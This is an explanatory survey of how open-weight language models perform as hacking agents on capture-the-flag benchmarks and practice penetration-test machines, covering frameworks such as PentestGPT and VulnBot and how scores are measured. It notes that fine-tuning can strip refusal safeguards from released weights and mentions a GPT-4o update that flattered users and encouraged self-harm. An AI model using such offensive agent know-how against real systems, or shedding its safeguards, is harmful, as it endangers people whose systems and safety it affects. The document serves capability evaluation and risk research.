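# Open-weight models in capture-the-flag and penetration-testing agent frameworks

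## What is measured: open-weight models, hacking exercises and agent frameworks

Since 2023, researchers have tested the hacking skills of language models on exercises that security students and professionals already use. In some exercises the solver must recover a hidden string, and in others it must break into a practice machine or small network. A language model by itself only produces text, so each experiment also needs an agent framework, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and decides when to stop. Many papers call this software a scaffold or a harness. The score depends on both the model and the framework, so a low score may mean that the model knows little about security, or only that the framework suited it badly.

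### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) avoids that term for most of them because the usual release leaves out the training data and training pipeline.

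For hacking, the difference lies in what a developer can still do after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, put a filter in front of the model, or withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It has no such option with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. People download that model more than three million times a month, and nobody can recall the copies. The loss of control is permanent, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

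Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard is in the weights themselves, but fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) can undo it. Researchers have looked for ways to make weights resist such tampering, but according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples are enough to reverse these protections. Many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but the concern in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the few who are highly motivated.

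A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, which has markedly reduced models' knowledge of some topics in biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If outsiders can remove the safeguards and developers cannot easily leave out the knowledge, the risk from an open-weight model depends heavily on its hacking ability, which the exercises try to measure.

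Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on their own computers, adapt them, and use them to look for flaws or respond to an intrusion without depending on a few companies. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, also argue that the added risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. That seems right for the largest models, but it is less reassuring about mid-sized ones. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors in one machine and fine-tuned it on sixteen across two machines.

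Most experiments run a model zero-shot, meaning as released and without further training for the task. An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its zero-shot score is closer to a lower bound on its capability than to an upper bound. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, and few do.

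### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag. Benchmarks use the "jeopardy" style, in which each challenge stands alone and comes with a short description and any files or server it needs. In one easy challenge from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, the solver gets a program file and must find the flag without running the program. The flag is stored in the file as ordinary text, surrounded by machine code. The solver can use a standard utility to print all the readable text in the file, then search for "picoCTF", the prefix of the contest's flags.

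Contests sort their challenges by skill. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, use six common categories:

- **Cryptography:** recover a message from encryption that someone has designed or used badly.
- **Forensics:** find the flag in digital evidence such as corrupted files or recorded network traffic. In one example a file of seemingly random numbers is really a QR code.
- **Binary exploitation** (or "pwn"): make a running program misbehave through a flaw such as a memory error.
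- **Reverse engineering:** work out what a compiled program does without its source code.
- **Web:** exploit a flaw in a website.
- **Miscellaneous:** anything else, from data analysis to Android apps.

Three collections of such challenges recur in the research. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) presented InterCode-CTF, which has 100 high-school tasks from picoCTF. NYU CTF Bench has 200 university-level challenges from CSAW, a yearly contest that students at New York University organise. Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions.

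The levels describe the contests, and single tasks can be much easier or harder than the label suggests. In Cybench, the fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and 24 hours 54 minutes on the hardest. Yang and colleagues averaged 3.5 minutes on the high-school tasks, so the easiest professional tasks may be no harder than a typical high-school task, although times from teams racing in a contest and from two researchers assembling a benchmark aren't directly comparable. The mix of skills also differs, with binary exploitation and web challenges making up 6 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF and 58 of the 200 in NYU CTF Bench. Because all the tasks come from public contests, a model's training data may have included some of them or their solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks from 2022 to 2024 to limit this contamination.

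### Penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In most tests, testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one machine or several, that together give more access than any single one would. Discovery and attack repeat, because a successful attack often yields only a foothold, from which the tester returns to discovery and finds further machines to try.

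A penetration test has no single flag that marks its end. It usually produces a report that lists the weaknesses, rates their risk and suggests remedies. Researchers who test a model on practice machines therefore have to choose a measure of success, such as the number of intrusion stages the agent completes, and different measures give different scores.

Penetration tests also differ from most CTF challenges in that a failed attempt can make later ones harder. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if it keeps traces of earlier actions. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a network may block an address that has sent suspicious traffic. An agent working on a local file can start again with a fresh copy. Researchers can usually reset a practice machine too, so laboratory results that allow many attempts overstate what an agent could do on a live network.

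### The agent loop

Zhang and colleagues describe the work of an agent as a cycle of three operations, and most other frameworks follow the same pattern. On turn t:

- Act: r_t, a_t = Act(m_t)
- Execute: s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t)
- Update: m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t)

Here m is the agent's memory, r is the model's response, a is the action in that response, s is the state of the computer, and o is the observation (the output that comes back).

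At the start, the memory contains only the task text, which includes the challenge description, a list of files and sometimes a server address. The framework sends this text to the model and parses the response, looking for a command in the expected place and format. It runs the command in a container, an isolated environment where a mistaken command cannot damage the host computer. The framework then adds the response and the command's output or error message to memory, and the next turn begins. The cycle stops when the agent submits the flag or reaches a limit. The full record of turns is called the agent's trajectory.

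GPT-4's trajectory on the picoCTF task above was short. Its first command listed the files, its second checked that the text-extracting utility was present, and its third ran the utility on the file and searched the output for "picoCTF".

Whether an environment can parse a model's commands can decide the result of a test. In *InterCode*, the general coding benchmark on which InterCode-CTF builds, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) count an action as admissible only if the environment can parse and execute it. On CTF tasks, they could not get the open-weight models Vicuna-13B and StarChat-16B, or the closed GPT-3.5, to produce well-formed commands consistently. Such failures are almost no evidence of what a model knows about security. Frameworks can reduce the problem. Shao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had a built-in way to request a tool but the open-weight Llama 3 and Mixtral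 did not, so their framework put the tool instructions into structured text that those models could use.

### What a framework can change

A designer can change the output format, tools, turn limit, memory, planning and number of attempts without modifying the model.

Cybench's standard framework keeps only the opening prompt and the last three turns in memory. To compensate, the framework requires each response to have five fields: a reflection on the last output, a plan with the current status, a thought, a log of past work, and the action. The log lets the model keep a finding after the original output has dropped out of memory. Zhang and colleagues also capped each response at 2,000 tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing under that cap, so they raised its limit to 32,768. If they had held it to the same cap as the other models, its score would have reflected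 the token limit.

The three benchmarks began with quite different settings:

| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Yang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| What the model can do | Run Bash or Python code | Run commands, create files, disassemble and decompile programs, check a flag, give up | Run Bash commands, submit an answer |
| What ends an attempt | The correct flag, or 10 turns | The correct flag, giving up, or a limit on turns or tokens | The first answer, or 15 turns |
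| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 | 1 when comparing models, 3 when comparing frameworks |

Benchmarks differ even in how they treat wrong answers. An agent on InterCode-CTF can keep guessing until its turns run out, whereas on Cybench its first answer is final. Later researchers changed these settings, often for good reasons. Wei and colleagues, for example, removed the "give up" tool from the NYU framework so that the agent would persist.

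Fine-tuning stands apart from all this, since it alters the model and leaves the framework as it was.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

Of all these settings, the number of attempts has the most predictable effect. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Run the agent n times on a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Then

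pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. Researchers compute the value for each task and average over the benchmark.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 attempts. There are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to pick five of the twelve attempts. Nine attempts failed, so C(9, 5) = 126 of those picks contain no success. That makes pass@5 equal to 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. With the same model and tools, pass@1 is 3/12, or 0.25.

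A simpler method takes the observed success rate of 0.25 and computes 1 − (1 − 0.25)^5, or about 0.76. Chen and colleagues showed that this method underestimates pass@k on average, because the observed rate is uncertain and underestimating it lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The standard formula is unbiased. If fewer than k attempts failed, it gives 1, because every set of k attempts must then include a success.

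The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions, so it does not apply when the framework rewrites the prompt after each failure. Wei and colleagues tried such rewriting and instead counted the tasks that the agent had solved by the k-th attempt. A high pass@k is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can recognise the one success and tolerate the failures. In a CTF, the flag confirms success. On a live network, an attacker often cannot tolerate repeated failures, and Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for stateful environments.

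### Two kinds of comparison

Researchers run one model in different frameworks to measure what a framework contributes, and different models in one framework to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Cybench does both. It tests eight models, three of them open-weight, in the same framework, and then tests the two strongest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four frameworks. Both of those models are closed, so the second experiment cannot show how a better framework would have affected the open-weight models.

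A shared framework can also favor some models over others. In the Cybench experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more tasks when given web search and a fuller terminal, while GPT-4o solved fewer. Both are closed models, but the gap between an open and a closed model may likewise widen or shrink from one framework to another. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable because the model, tools, turn limit and number of attempts may all differ at once. A higher score then cannot be attributed to any one of them.

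## PentestGPT and its automated successors on vulnerable practice machines

A break-in has to combine small findings, such as an open port, a password in a file and a program that runs with more rights than it needs. In 2023 language models kept losing track of these findings, so researchers built frameworks to help them. PentestGPT, the best known, still relied on a person to carry out the commands. Later frameworks ran the commands automatically, and some of the experiments with them used open-weight models.

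### PentestGPT and the person at the keyboard

In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) with almost no framework. They described a target to the model, carried out what it suggested and pasted the results back. Their 13 targets came from HackTheBox and VulnHub, which offer deliberately vulnerable machines for practice. To credit partial progress, they divided the standard solutions into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning for open ports or exploiting a particular flaw.

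Lost context was the most common cause of failure, ahead of faulty commands. The models also tended to keep working on whatever they had looked at last. On one VulnHub machine, an attacker has to combine a service that accepts file uploads with a website that displays the same files. The bare model found the upload weakness but never connected it to the website.

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each of which has a separate conversation with the model. The reasoning module keeps track of the overall test and picks the next task. The generation module turns that task into detailed steps, and the steps into exact commands or instructions for a graphical program. It starts a new conversation for each task so that details from one don't interfere with the next. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code before they go to the other two modules.

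PentestGPT keeps its overall picture of the test in a task tree, a numbered outline in plain text. "Test the FTP service" might be entry 2.1, with a login test and an upload test beneath it, each with its status. After every result, the model rewrites the outline, and a further step compares the new version with the old one to check that only the lowest entries have changed. In an example from HackTheBox, a scan found three open ports. The reasoning module added tasks for the website and the remote-login service and chose the website as the more promising. The generation module then wrote a command for a common web scanner. A person ran the command and entered its output, and the cycle began again.

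The testers were supposed to run commands and report results without adding any expertise, though they had to describe images in words and they corrected commands the model had written for an older version of a tool. In practice, it is hard to keep the user's expertise out. Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, examined a video in which Deng uses PentestGPT on a HackTheBox machine. Deng works out without the model's help that a firewall is blocking a tool, selects the useful part of the output, and reads an exploit and writes a script from it. The video is a demonstration, not a scored run, but it leaves open how much of PentestGPT's success came from its users.

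Each model had five tries at each target, and a sub-task counted if any try completed it. Bare GPT-3.5 completed 42 of the 182 sub-tasks and bare GPT-4 completed 87. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT raised completion by 228.6% over GPT-3.5 and by 58.6% over GPT-4. Both percentages correspond to the same score, 138 sub-tasks, so the larger one seems to compare PentestGPT running GPT-4 with bare GPT-3.5, which mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of the framework. The 58.6% is the fairer measure of what the framework added, but it may be too high, because the latest version of the paper also lists 95 sub-tasks for bare GPT-4, which would make the gain about 45%.

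PentestGPT raised the number of machines completed from five to eight with GPT-4 and from one to two with GPT-3.5. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-3.5's weaker knowledge of penetration testing, which better organisation cannot supply. They also tested PentestGPT on ten HackTheBox machines that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. It took over five of them at least once in five attempts each, but only 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded.

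Removing only the parsing module from PentestGPT changed little. Removing only the reasoning module, and with it the task tree, left PentestGPT completing just 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed with no framework, because the generation module's long output filled up the conversation. With only the generation module removed, PentestGPT scored slightly above GPT-4 alone. The gain seems to have depended on the reasoning and generation modules working together.

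### Llama 3.1 against GPT-4o

PentestGPT's own evaluation used only closed models. Isozaki and colleagues tested the tool with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and with GPT-4o on 13 VulnHub machines (seven easy, four medium and two hard), and divided the solutions into 152 tasks. Their scores aren't comparable with those on the 182 sub-tasks in PentestGPT's own evaluation, because the machines and task boundaries differ.

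Because human testers still had to carry out the commands, Isozaki and colleagues wrote 25 rules to limit what the testers could contribute. Testers gave no hints, pasted in the full source of web pages, and did only things that required no security knowledge. The model had five attempts at each step, except the opening reconnaissance step, where it had ten. If it still failed, the testers told it the correct command and the outcome, then went on to the next task.

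Supplying the answers let every task be scored, including late ones that neither model would have reached alone. For the same reason, a model that completes 40% of the tasks would not get 40% of the way into a machine. Neither model took full control of any machine without at least one failure.

Summed over the three difficulty levels, the results are:

| Category | Tasks | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
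|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (finding out what the machine runs) | 72 | 32 (44%) | 29 (40%) |
| General techniques (such as analysing code) | 14 | 8 (57%) | 5 (36%) |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 44 | 17 (39%) | 11 (25%) |
| Privilege escalation (turning limited access into full control) | 22 | 8 (36%) | 7 (32%) |
| All | 152 | 65 (43%) | 52 (34%) |

Llama completed more tasks than GPT-4o at every difficulty level, but most of its lead came from the easy machines, where it completed 29 of 50 tasks and GPT-4o completed 19. On the medium machines, Llama completed 26 of 66 tasks and GPT-4o 25, and on the hard ones, Llama completed 10 of 36 and GPT-4o 8.

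Llama's lead over GPT-4o was surprising in 2024, because an open-weight model had beaten one of the leading closed models, but there are several reasons to doubt that it reflects a real difference in skill. One is that Isozaki and colleagues adapted the prompts only for Llama. PentestGPT's standard prompts made Llama answer so briefly that it lost track of its tasks, so the researchers added a request to be "helpful and comprehensive" and to include commands where possible. This is defensible, because the standard prompts came from work with OpenAI's models and may already have suited GPT-4o. But the researchers didn't look for a similar improvement for GPT-4o, and they didn't score Llama on the standard prompts for comparison.

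The testers may also have helped Llama more. It tended to give general advice, so they had to ask which command it meant. Under the rules, a clarification did not count as an attempt, so Llama may in effect have had more chances.

Finally, the sample is small, with only one run per model on each machine. Llama did better on seven machines, GPT-4o on two, and they tied on four. If the models were equally good, nine untied machines would still split 7–2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. Counting the 152 tasks instead of the 13 machines helps less than it seems to, because tasks on the same machine are related.

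Isozaki and colleagues suggest that Llama did better because it was more forgetful. GPT-4o often stuck with an approach after the testers had told it several times that it wasn't working, whereas Llama changed course more readily. If they are right, forgetfulness, the weakness PentestGPT was built to correct, was partly an advantage, but they did not test the idea. The machines were at least two years old and had public walkthroughs, which may have been in the training data, although that would apply to both models. The experiment is weak evidence that Llama had overtaken GPT-4o, but better evidence that it was not far behind when used in this framework with a person helping.

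### Three changes to PentestGPT

Isozaki and colleagues then tried to improve the framework. Each module in PentestGPT sees only the last five exchanges. On one machine, GPT-4o found the credentials for a remote-login service, but by then the service was no longer in its context. The researchers tested three changes with Llama on two machines, Funbox and Symfonos 2, adding each change to the previous ones.

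With the first change, the framework kept a running summary of all the earlier summaries, including which services had turned out to be vulnerable and which had not, and passed it to the model each time.

Next they replaced the task tree with a structured to-do list. In PentestGPT the tree is only text, and the model can garble it when rewriting it. In the new version the model used tools to add or remove tasks and to mark each one as to do, in progress or done, with only one task in progress at a time.

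The last change had the framework search a copy of HackTricks, a public reference on hacking techniques, and give the model the two passages that best matched the current situation.

| Version (changes are cumulative) | Funbox (8 tasks) | Symfonos 2 (13 tasks) | Both (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| With running summary | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| And to-do list | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| And reference text | 6 | 8 | 14 |

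The summary helped with one exploitation task on each machine. The to-do list helped on Funbox but not on Symfonos 2. There, Llama added every item from a long list of programs as a separate task and kept working through them despite corrections. When the designers encouraged Llama to delete more tasks, it deleted useful ones. With the reference text, Llama completed a privilege-escalation task on Symfonos 2 that it had failed in every other version.

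The rise from 9 to 14 is large, and it came without any change to the model. But each version had a single run on two machines, so a difference of one or two tasks may be chance. The experiment also didn't test the reference text without the to-do list. Isozaki and colleagues think a good agent may need the summary and the reference text, but are unsure about the list. To save money, they gave Llama a context window of 8,000 tokens in this experiment instead of the 128,000 used in the main comparison, which may have exaggerated the usefulness of the memory aids. They did not make the same changes for GPT-4o, so the results can't show how the changes would affect the gap between the two models.

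### What a person adds, and what happens without one

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the value of human help. In each of the benchmark's 33 tasks, the agent must break into a vulnerable container and read a flag. Twenty-two tasks are basic exercises like those in security courses, and 11 use real, publicly known vulnerabilities. The main runs used GPT-4o.

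Working alone, the agent solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%). When a person broke the job into sub-tasks and handed them over one at a time, it solved 21 (64%). On the real vulnerabilities, the number solved rose from 1 of 11 to 8. The agent still chose and ran every command, but the person read its reports and could tell it that it had made a mistake or should keep looking. Some of the gain may have come from the framework clearing the agent's memory after each sub-task, which left the model with less text to read, rather than from the person's judgement.

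Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VulnBot*, ran open-weight models on the same 33 tasks without human involvement. Before building their framework, they studied how Llama models failed on the basic exercises when used alone. Lost context accounted for 42% of the failures, followed by failed tools and wrong command parameters at about a fifth each. Lost context was also the most common cause of failure for the closed models that Deng and colleagues tested in 2023.

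VulnBot splits a test into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and gives each phase to an agent with its own role and tools. Within a phase, a planner lists the tasks and how they depend on each other, so that the agent logs in to a machine before searching it, for example. Another module turns the next task into a command, and software runs it. The model then judges whether the task succeeded, and the planner revises the list, keeping completed tasks and reconsidering failed ones. At the end of a phase, a summariser passes the main findings and the access gained so far to the next agent.

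For comparison, Kong and colleagues tested the same models on their own and in an automated version of PentestGPT, in which software ran the commands and returned the results directly to the model. Each model attempted each task five times.

| Model and framework | Tasks solved (of 33) | Sub-tasks completed in at least one run (of 210) | Sub-tasks completed over all five runs (of 1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|
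| Llama 3.3 70B, bare | 2 | 94 | 332 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, automated PentestGPT | 2 | 73 | 239 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, VulnBot | 6 | 125 | 465 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, bare | 3 | 103 | 260 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, automated PentestGPT | 3 | 84 | 181 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, VulnBot | 10 | 145 | 524 |

VulnBot roughly tripled the number of tasks each model solved. When the models ran on their own, the 405B model looked less reliable than the 70B model because it completed fewer sub-tasks over all five runs, but in VulnBot it completed more.

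Automated PentestGPT did worse on sub-tasks than using no framework. Its prompts are designed for a person who can interpret vague advice and notice when something has gone wrong, and the automated version had no such person. Kong and colleagues built this version as a baseline for their own system, so a more careful adaptation might have done better.

The VulnBot paper also reports that Llama 405B in VulnBot solved 10 tasks, against 7 for GPT-4o. This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4o figure comes from Gioacchini and colleagues, who used a different framework and allowed 30 or 60 steps per task, where VulnBot allowed 15. The higher step limit favors GPT-4o, but the way of counting favors Llama. Llama 405B's runs in VulnBot included 19 successes and 146 failures (9 in reconnaissance, 32 in scanning and 105 in exploitation), for a total of 165, or five runs at each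 of 33 tasks. Nineteen successes in five runs is about four tasks per run, so the 10 are almost certainly tasks that the agent solved at least once in five tries. GPT-4o's 7 appear to come from one try at each task, so it probably did better per try.

The gain over the bare model remains after this correction, since bare Llama 405B succeeded in only 7 of its 165 runs. Kong and colleagues also removed parts of VulnBot and reran the 405B model on the 11 real vulnerabilities. The full version completed 55 sub-tasks, compared with 32 without separate roles, 37 without the task graph and 27 without the summariser. None of the reduced versions solved a whole task. Without the summariser, which handles memory, VulnBot did slightly worse than the bare model, which completed 29 sub-tasks. PentestGPT also did no better than the model alone when its memory component was removed.

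VulnBot's results on full practice machines were more modest. Kong and colleagues chose six of the 13 machines that Isozaki and colleagues had used, avoiding those that require a person or image reading, and reported the best of five runs. On WestWild, Llama 405B completed 57% of the sub-tasks and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 completed 71%. On Victim1, they completed 33% and 83%, respectively.

Llama 405B took over one machine, WestWild, from start to finish after Kong and colleagues added retrieval from two websites, HackTricks and Hacking Articles. No model had done that in the experiment with human testers. However, Hacking Articles also publishes walkthroughs of VulnHub machines, and Kong and colleagues describe no step for removing them from the retrieval database. If the database included the WestWild walkthrough, the agent may have been following a published solution.

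### Open-weight models stage by stage

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on separate stages of a break-in, since a single score for the whole break-in does not show where a model went wrong. Its 346 tasks came from 12 vulnerable web systems. Each model received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake could not lower a later score. The table compares the three open-weight models with three of the six closed ones. The maximum for every score is 1.

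| Model | Finding weaknesses | Discarding those that don't apply | Choosing what to attack next | Writing an exploit that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120b (open) | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

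The first three columns measure agreement with human experts, and the last is the share of exploits that had the intended effect. The closed models in the table were clearly better at discarding weaknesses that did not apply, which often depends on reading version numbers correctly. Open and closed models were about equally bad at choosing the next attack. A ranking by published severity scores, without a language model, reached 0.245, close to the nine models' average of 0.25. Both DeepSeek models wrote more working exploits than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, though not more than Qwen-Max.

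The models judged each weakness separately and missed how one depends on another. In one system, an attacker must log in as administrator before being able to use a further flaw, but GPT-4o ranked the flaws without regard to that order. Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.32 to 0.55 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.28 to 0.48, but did not improve the scores of GPT-OSS-120b or GPT-4o. Telling the models the correct aim of each step, such as "log in as administrator", helped all four, raising DeepSeek-R1 to 0.66, DeepSeek-V3 to 0.58, GPT-OSS-120b to 0.57 and GPT-4o to 0.49. The open-weight models could therefore often pick the right weakness once told the goal.

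Yang and colleagues tested complete break-ins only with GPT-4o, using three runs on each of the 12 systems. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when security experts operated it and in 31% when software did, a difference of three runs out of 36. This benefit from human help is far smaller than the threefold gain in AutoPenBench. The likely reason is that in PentestGPT the person mainly carries out what the model decides, whereas in AutoPenBench the person decided what to do next.

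Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They built a simple pipeline that goes through the stages in order, and it succeeded in 31% of runs. Success rose to 50% when they gave it the experts' list of weaknesses, and to 67% when they also gave it the experts' choice of attacks. The remaining failures came from exploits that did not work.

VulnBot succeeded in 6% of runs on these systems, compared with 31% for automated PentestGPT, but VulnBot did better in the tests by Kong and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, targets, step limits and software to replace PentestGPT's human user, so neither shows that one framework is better in general.

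### Frameworks and newer models

Several of the same researchers contributed to a later study that used newer closed models. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing frameworks, including PentestGPT and VulnBot, on 104 web challenges. With GPT-4o, the frameworks solved between 27% and 39% of the challenges, and this time VulnBot came first and PentestGPT last. With GPT-5, they solved between 40% and 49%.

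Deng and colleagues conclude that much of what these frameworks do makes up for the weaknesses of older models. Summaries matter less when a model can hold a long record, and separate roles matter less when it can follow a long set of instructions. On the web challenges, the gap between frameworks narrows slightly with the newer model, from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues also report a narrowing on PentestGPT's 13 practice machines, from two machines to one, but they leave out Cochise, a framework that specialises in corporate Windows networks. Cochise compromised four machines with either model. When it is included, the gap grows from two machines (4–6 compromised) with GPT-4o to four (4–8) with GPT-5.

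The researchers' own new framework, PentestGPT v2, also shows that the framework still matters when the model is better. It gives the model documented interfaces to 38 security tools and stores its findings outside the conversation. It also estimates how hard each line of attack looks from the number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, past failures and how full the context is. The agent uses this estimate to decide whether to gather more information, attack or give up on that line. PentestGPT v2's reference text deliberately excludes walkthroughs, which VulnBot's database includes.

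With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the web challenges, while the best older framework solved 60% with the same model. On the practice machines, PentestGPT v2 compromised 12 of 13 and the best older framework compromised 9. In 2023, the original PentestGPT compromised eight of 13 using GPT-4, with a person carrying out the commands. These comparisons used only closed models, so they do not show whether an open-weight model would gain as much from the new design.

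## InterCode-CTF: how far simple framework changes raised scores

Experiments on practice machines usually cover few targets and few runs. InterCode-CTF has 100 short tasks that an agent can attempt repeatedly without human involvement, which makes it easier to measure how much a framework contributes. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, the best published score on it rose from 40% to 95%. Simple changes to the framework account for much of the rise, but the two scores are also based on different task lists and numbers of attempts.

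### The 2023 set-up

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Linux command line, a task description and ten turns. They instructed it to reply only with Bash or Python code, without explanations. The prompt also contained three worked examples. One was the text-search task described earlier, which is part of the benchmark, and the example included its flag, so GPT-4's score probably includes one answer that was already in the prompt.

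GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It did best on general skills (20 of 33), which mostly need familiarity with the command line, and much worse on reverse engineering (7 of 27) and cryptography (4 of 19). All of its successes came within the first four turns. After that, it tended to repeat earlier commands with small changes. In one failed run, it read a program's password in the source code, passed it to the program incorrectly, submitted the password itself as the flag, and then repeated almost the same steps.

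A longer turn limit alone would therefore have done little for GPT-4. Another constraint was how much information the model received. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this framework at Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems. Their version gave the model only its last five commands and their outputs, and cut each output to 500 characters, about the length of a short paragraph.

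No open-weight model has a score on the CTF tasks from 2023, because the two that Yang and colleagues tried, Vicuna-13B and StarChat-16B, did not format their commands reliably. With up to ten turns, each still completed about 24% of the ordinary Bash tasks in the same group's broader InterCode benchmark, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

### The scores and their denominators

After GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks, Google DeepMind reported in early 2024 that Gemini Ultra 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. Later that year EnIGMA, a framework that gives the model interactive tools such as a debugger, solved 72 of 100. In December 2024 Turtayev and colleagues reported solving 81 of 85.

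The 85-task set leaves out 15 of InterCode-CTF's 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched because a website had changed. These exclusions are reasonable, but a score of 81 out of 85 means only that the agent could solve at least 81 of the original 100 tasks.

The number of tasks behind Google DeepMind's score is less clear. Inspect Evals' *InterCode CTF*, a later implementation of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that the main text of the DeepMind paper mentions 19 excluded tasks, which leaves 81, but the appendix lists 26. Inspect Evals excludes 22.

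The last column of the table gives the possible range for each score on the full set. The lower figure assumes that the agent would have failed every excluded task, and the higher one that it would have solved them all.

| Date | Testers or framework, and model | Solved | Possible score on the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40 |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 24–43 |
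| 2024 | EnIGMA | 72 of 100 | 72 |
| 2024 | Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1-preview, one attempt | 76 of 85 | 76–91 |
| 2024 | Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1-preview, five attempts | 81 of 85 | 81–96 |
| 2026 | Inspect Evals, GPT-5.1 | 70 of 78 | 70–92 |
| 2026 | Inspect Evals, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 of 78 | 73–95 |

The comparison with EnIGMA changes most when scores are counted on the original 100 tasks. Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% with EnIGMA's 72%, a gap of 23 points. On the original set, their agent leads by at least nine tasks, or at least four with a single attempt. The 2023 score is also hard to compare directly, because GPT-4 solved at least one task by connecting to a live picoCTF server, and later researchers had to drop tasks that depended on such servers.

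The 2026 models score about as well as the 2024 agent. Their standard errors are around three percentage points, so the benchmark can no longer separate strong models from one another.

### What Palisade changed

Turtayev and colleagues first changed the basic loop, giving the agent its full history instead of the last five exchanges and keeping up to 3,500 characters of each output. They also raised the turn limit from 10 to 12, because agents often found a flag but had no turn left to submit it.

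Next, the researchers turned on structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes a model reply in a fixed format. The old framework had to pick the command out of free text. With structured output, GPT-4o more reliably wrote valid commands, ran Python code and submitted flags in the right form.

They moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and installed the programs and Python packages that models had tried to use in earlier runs. They also added a common CTF tool for cryptography challenges. To keep the agent simple and reliable, they banned text editors and other interactive programs, which EnIGMA allows.

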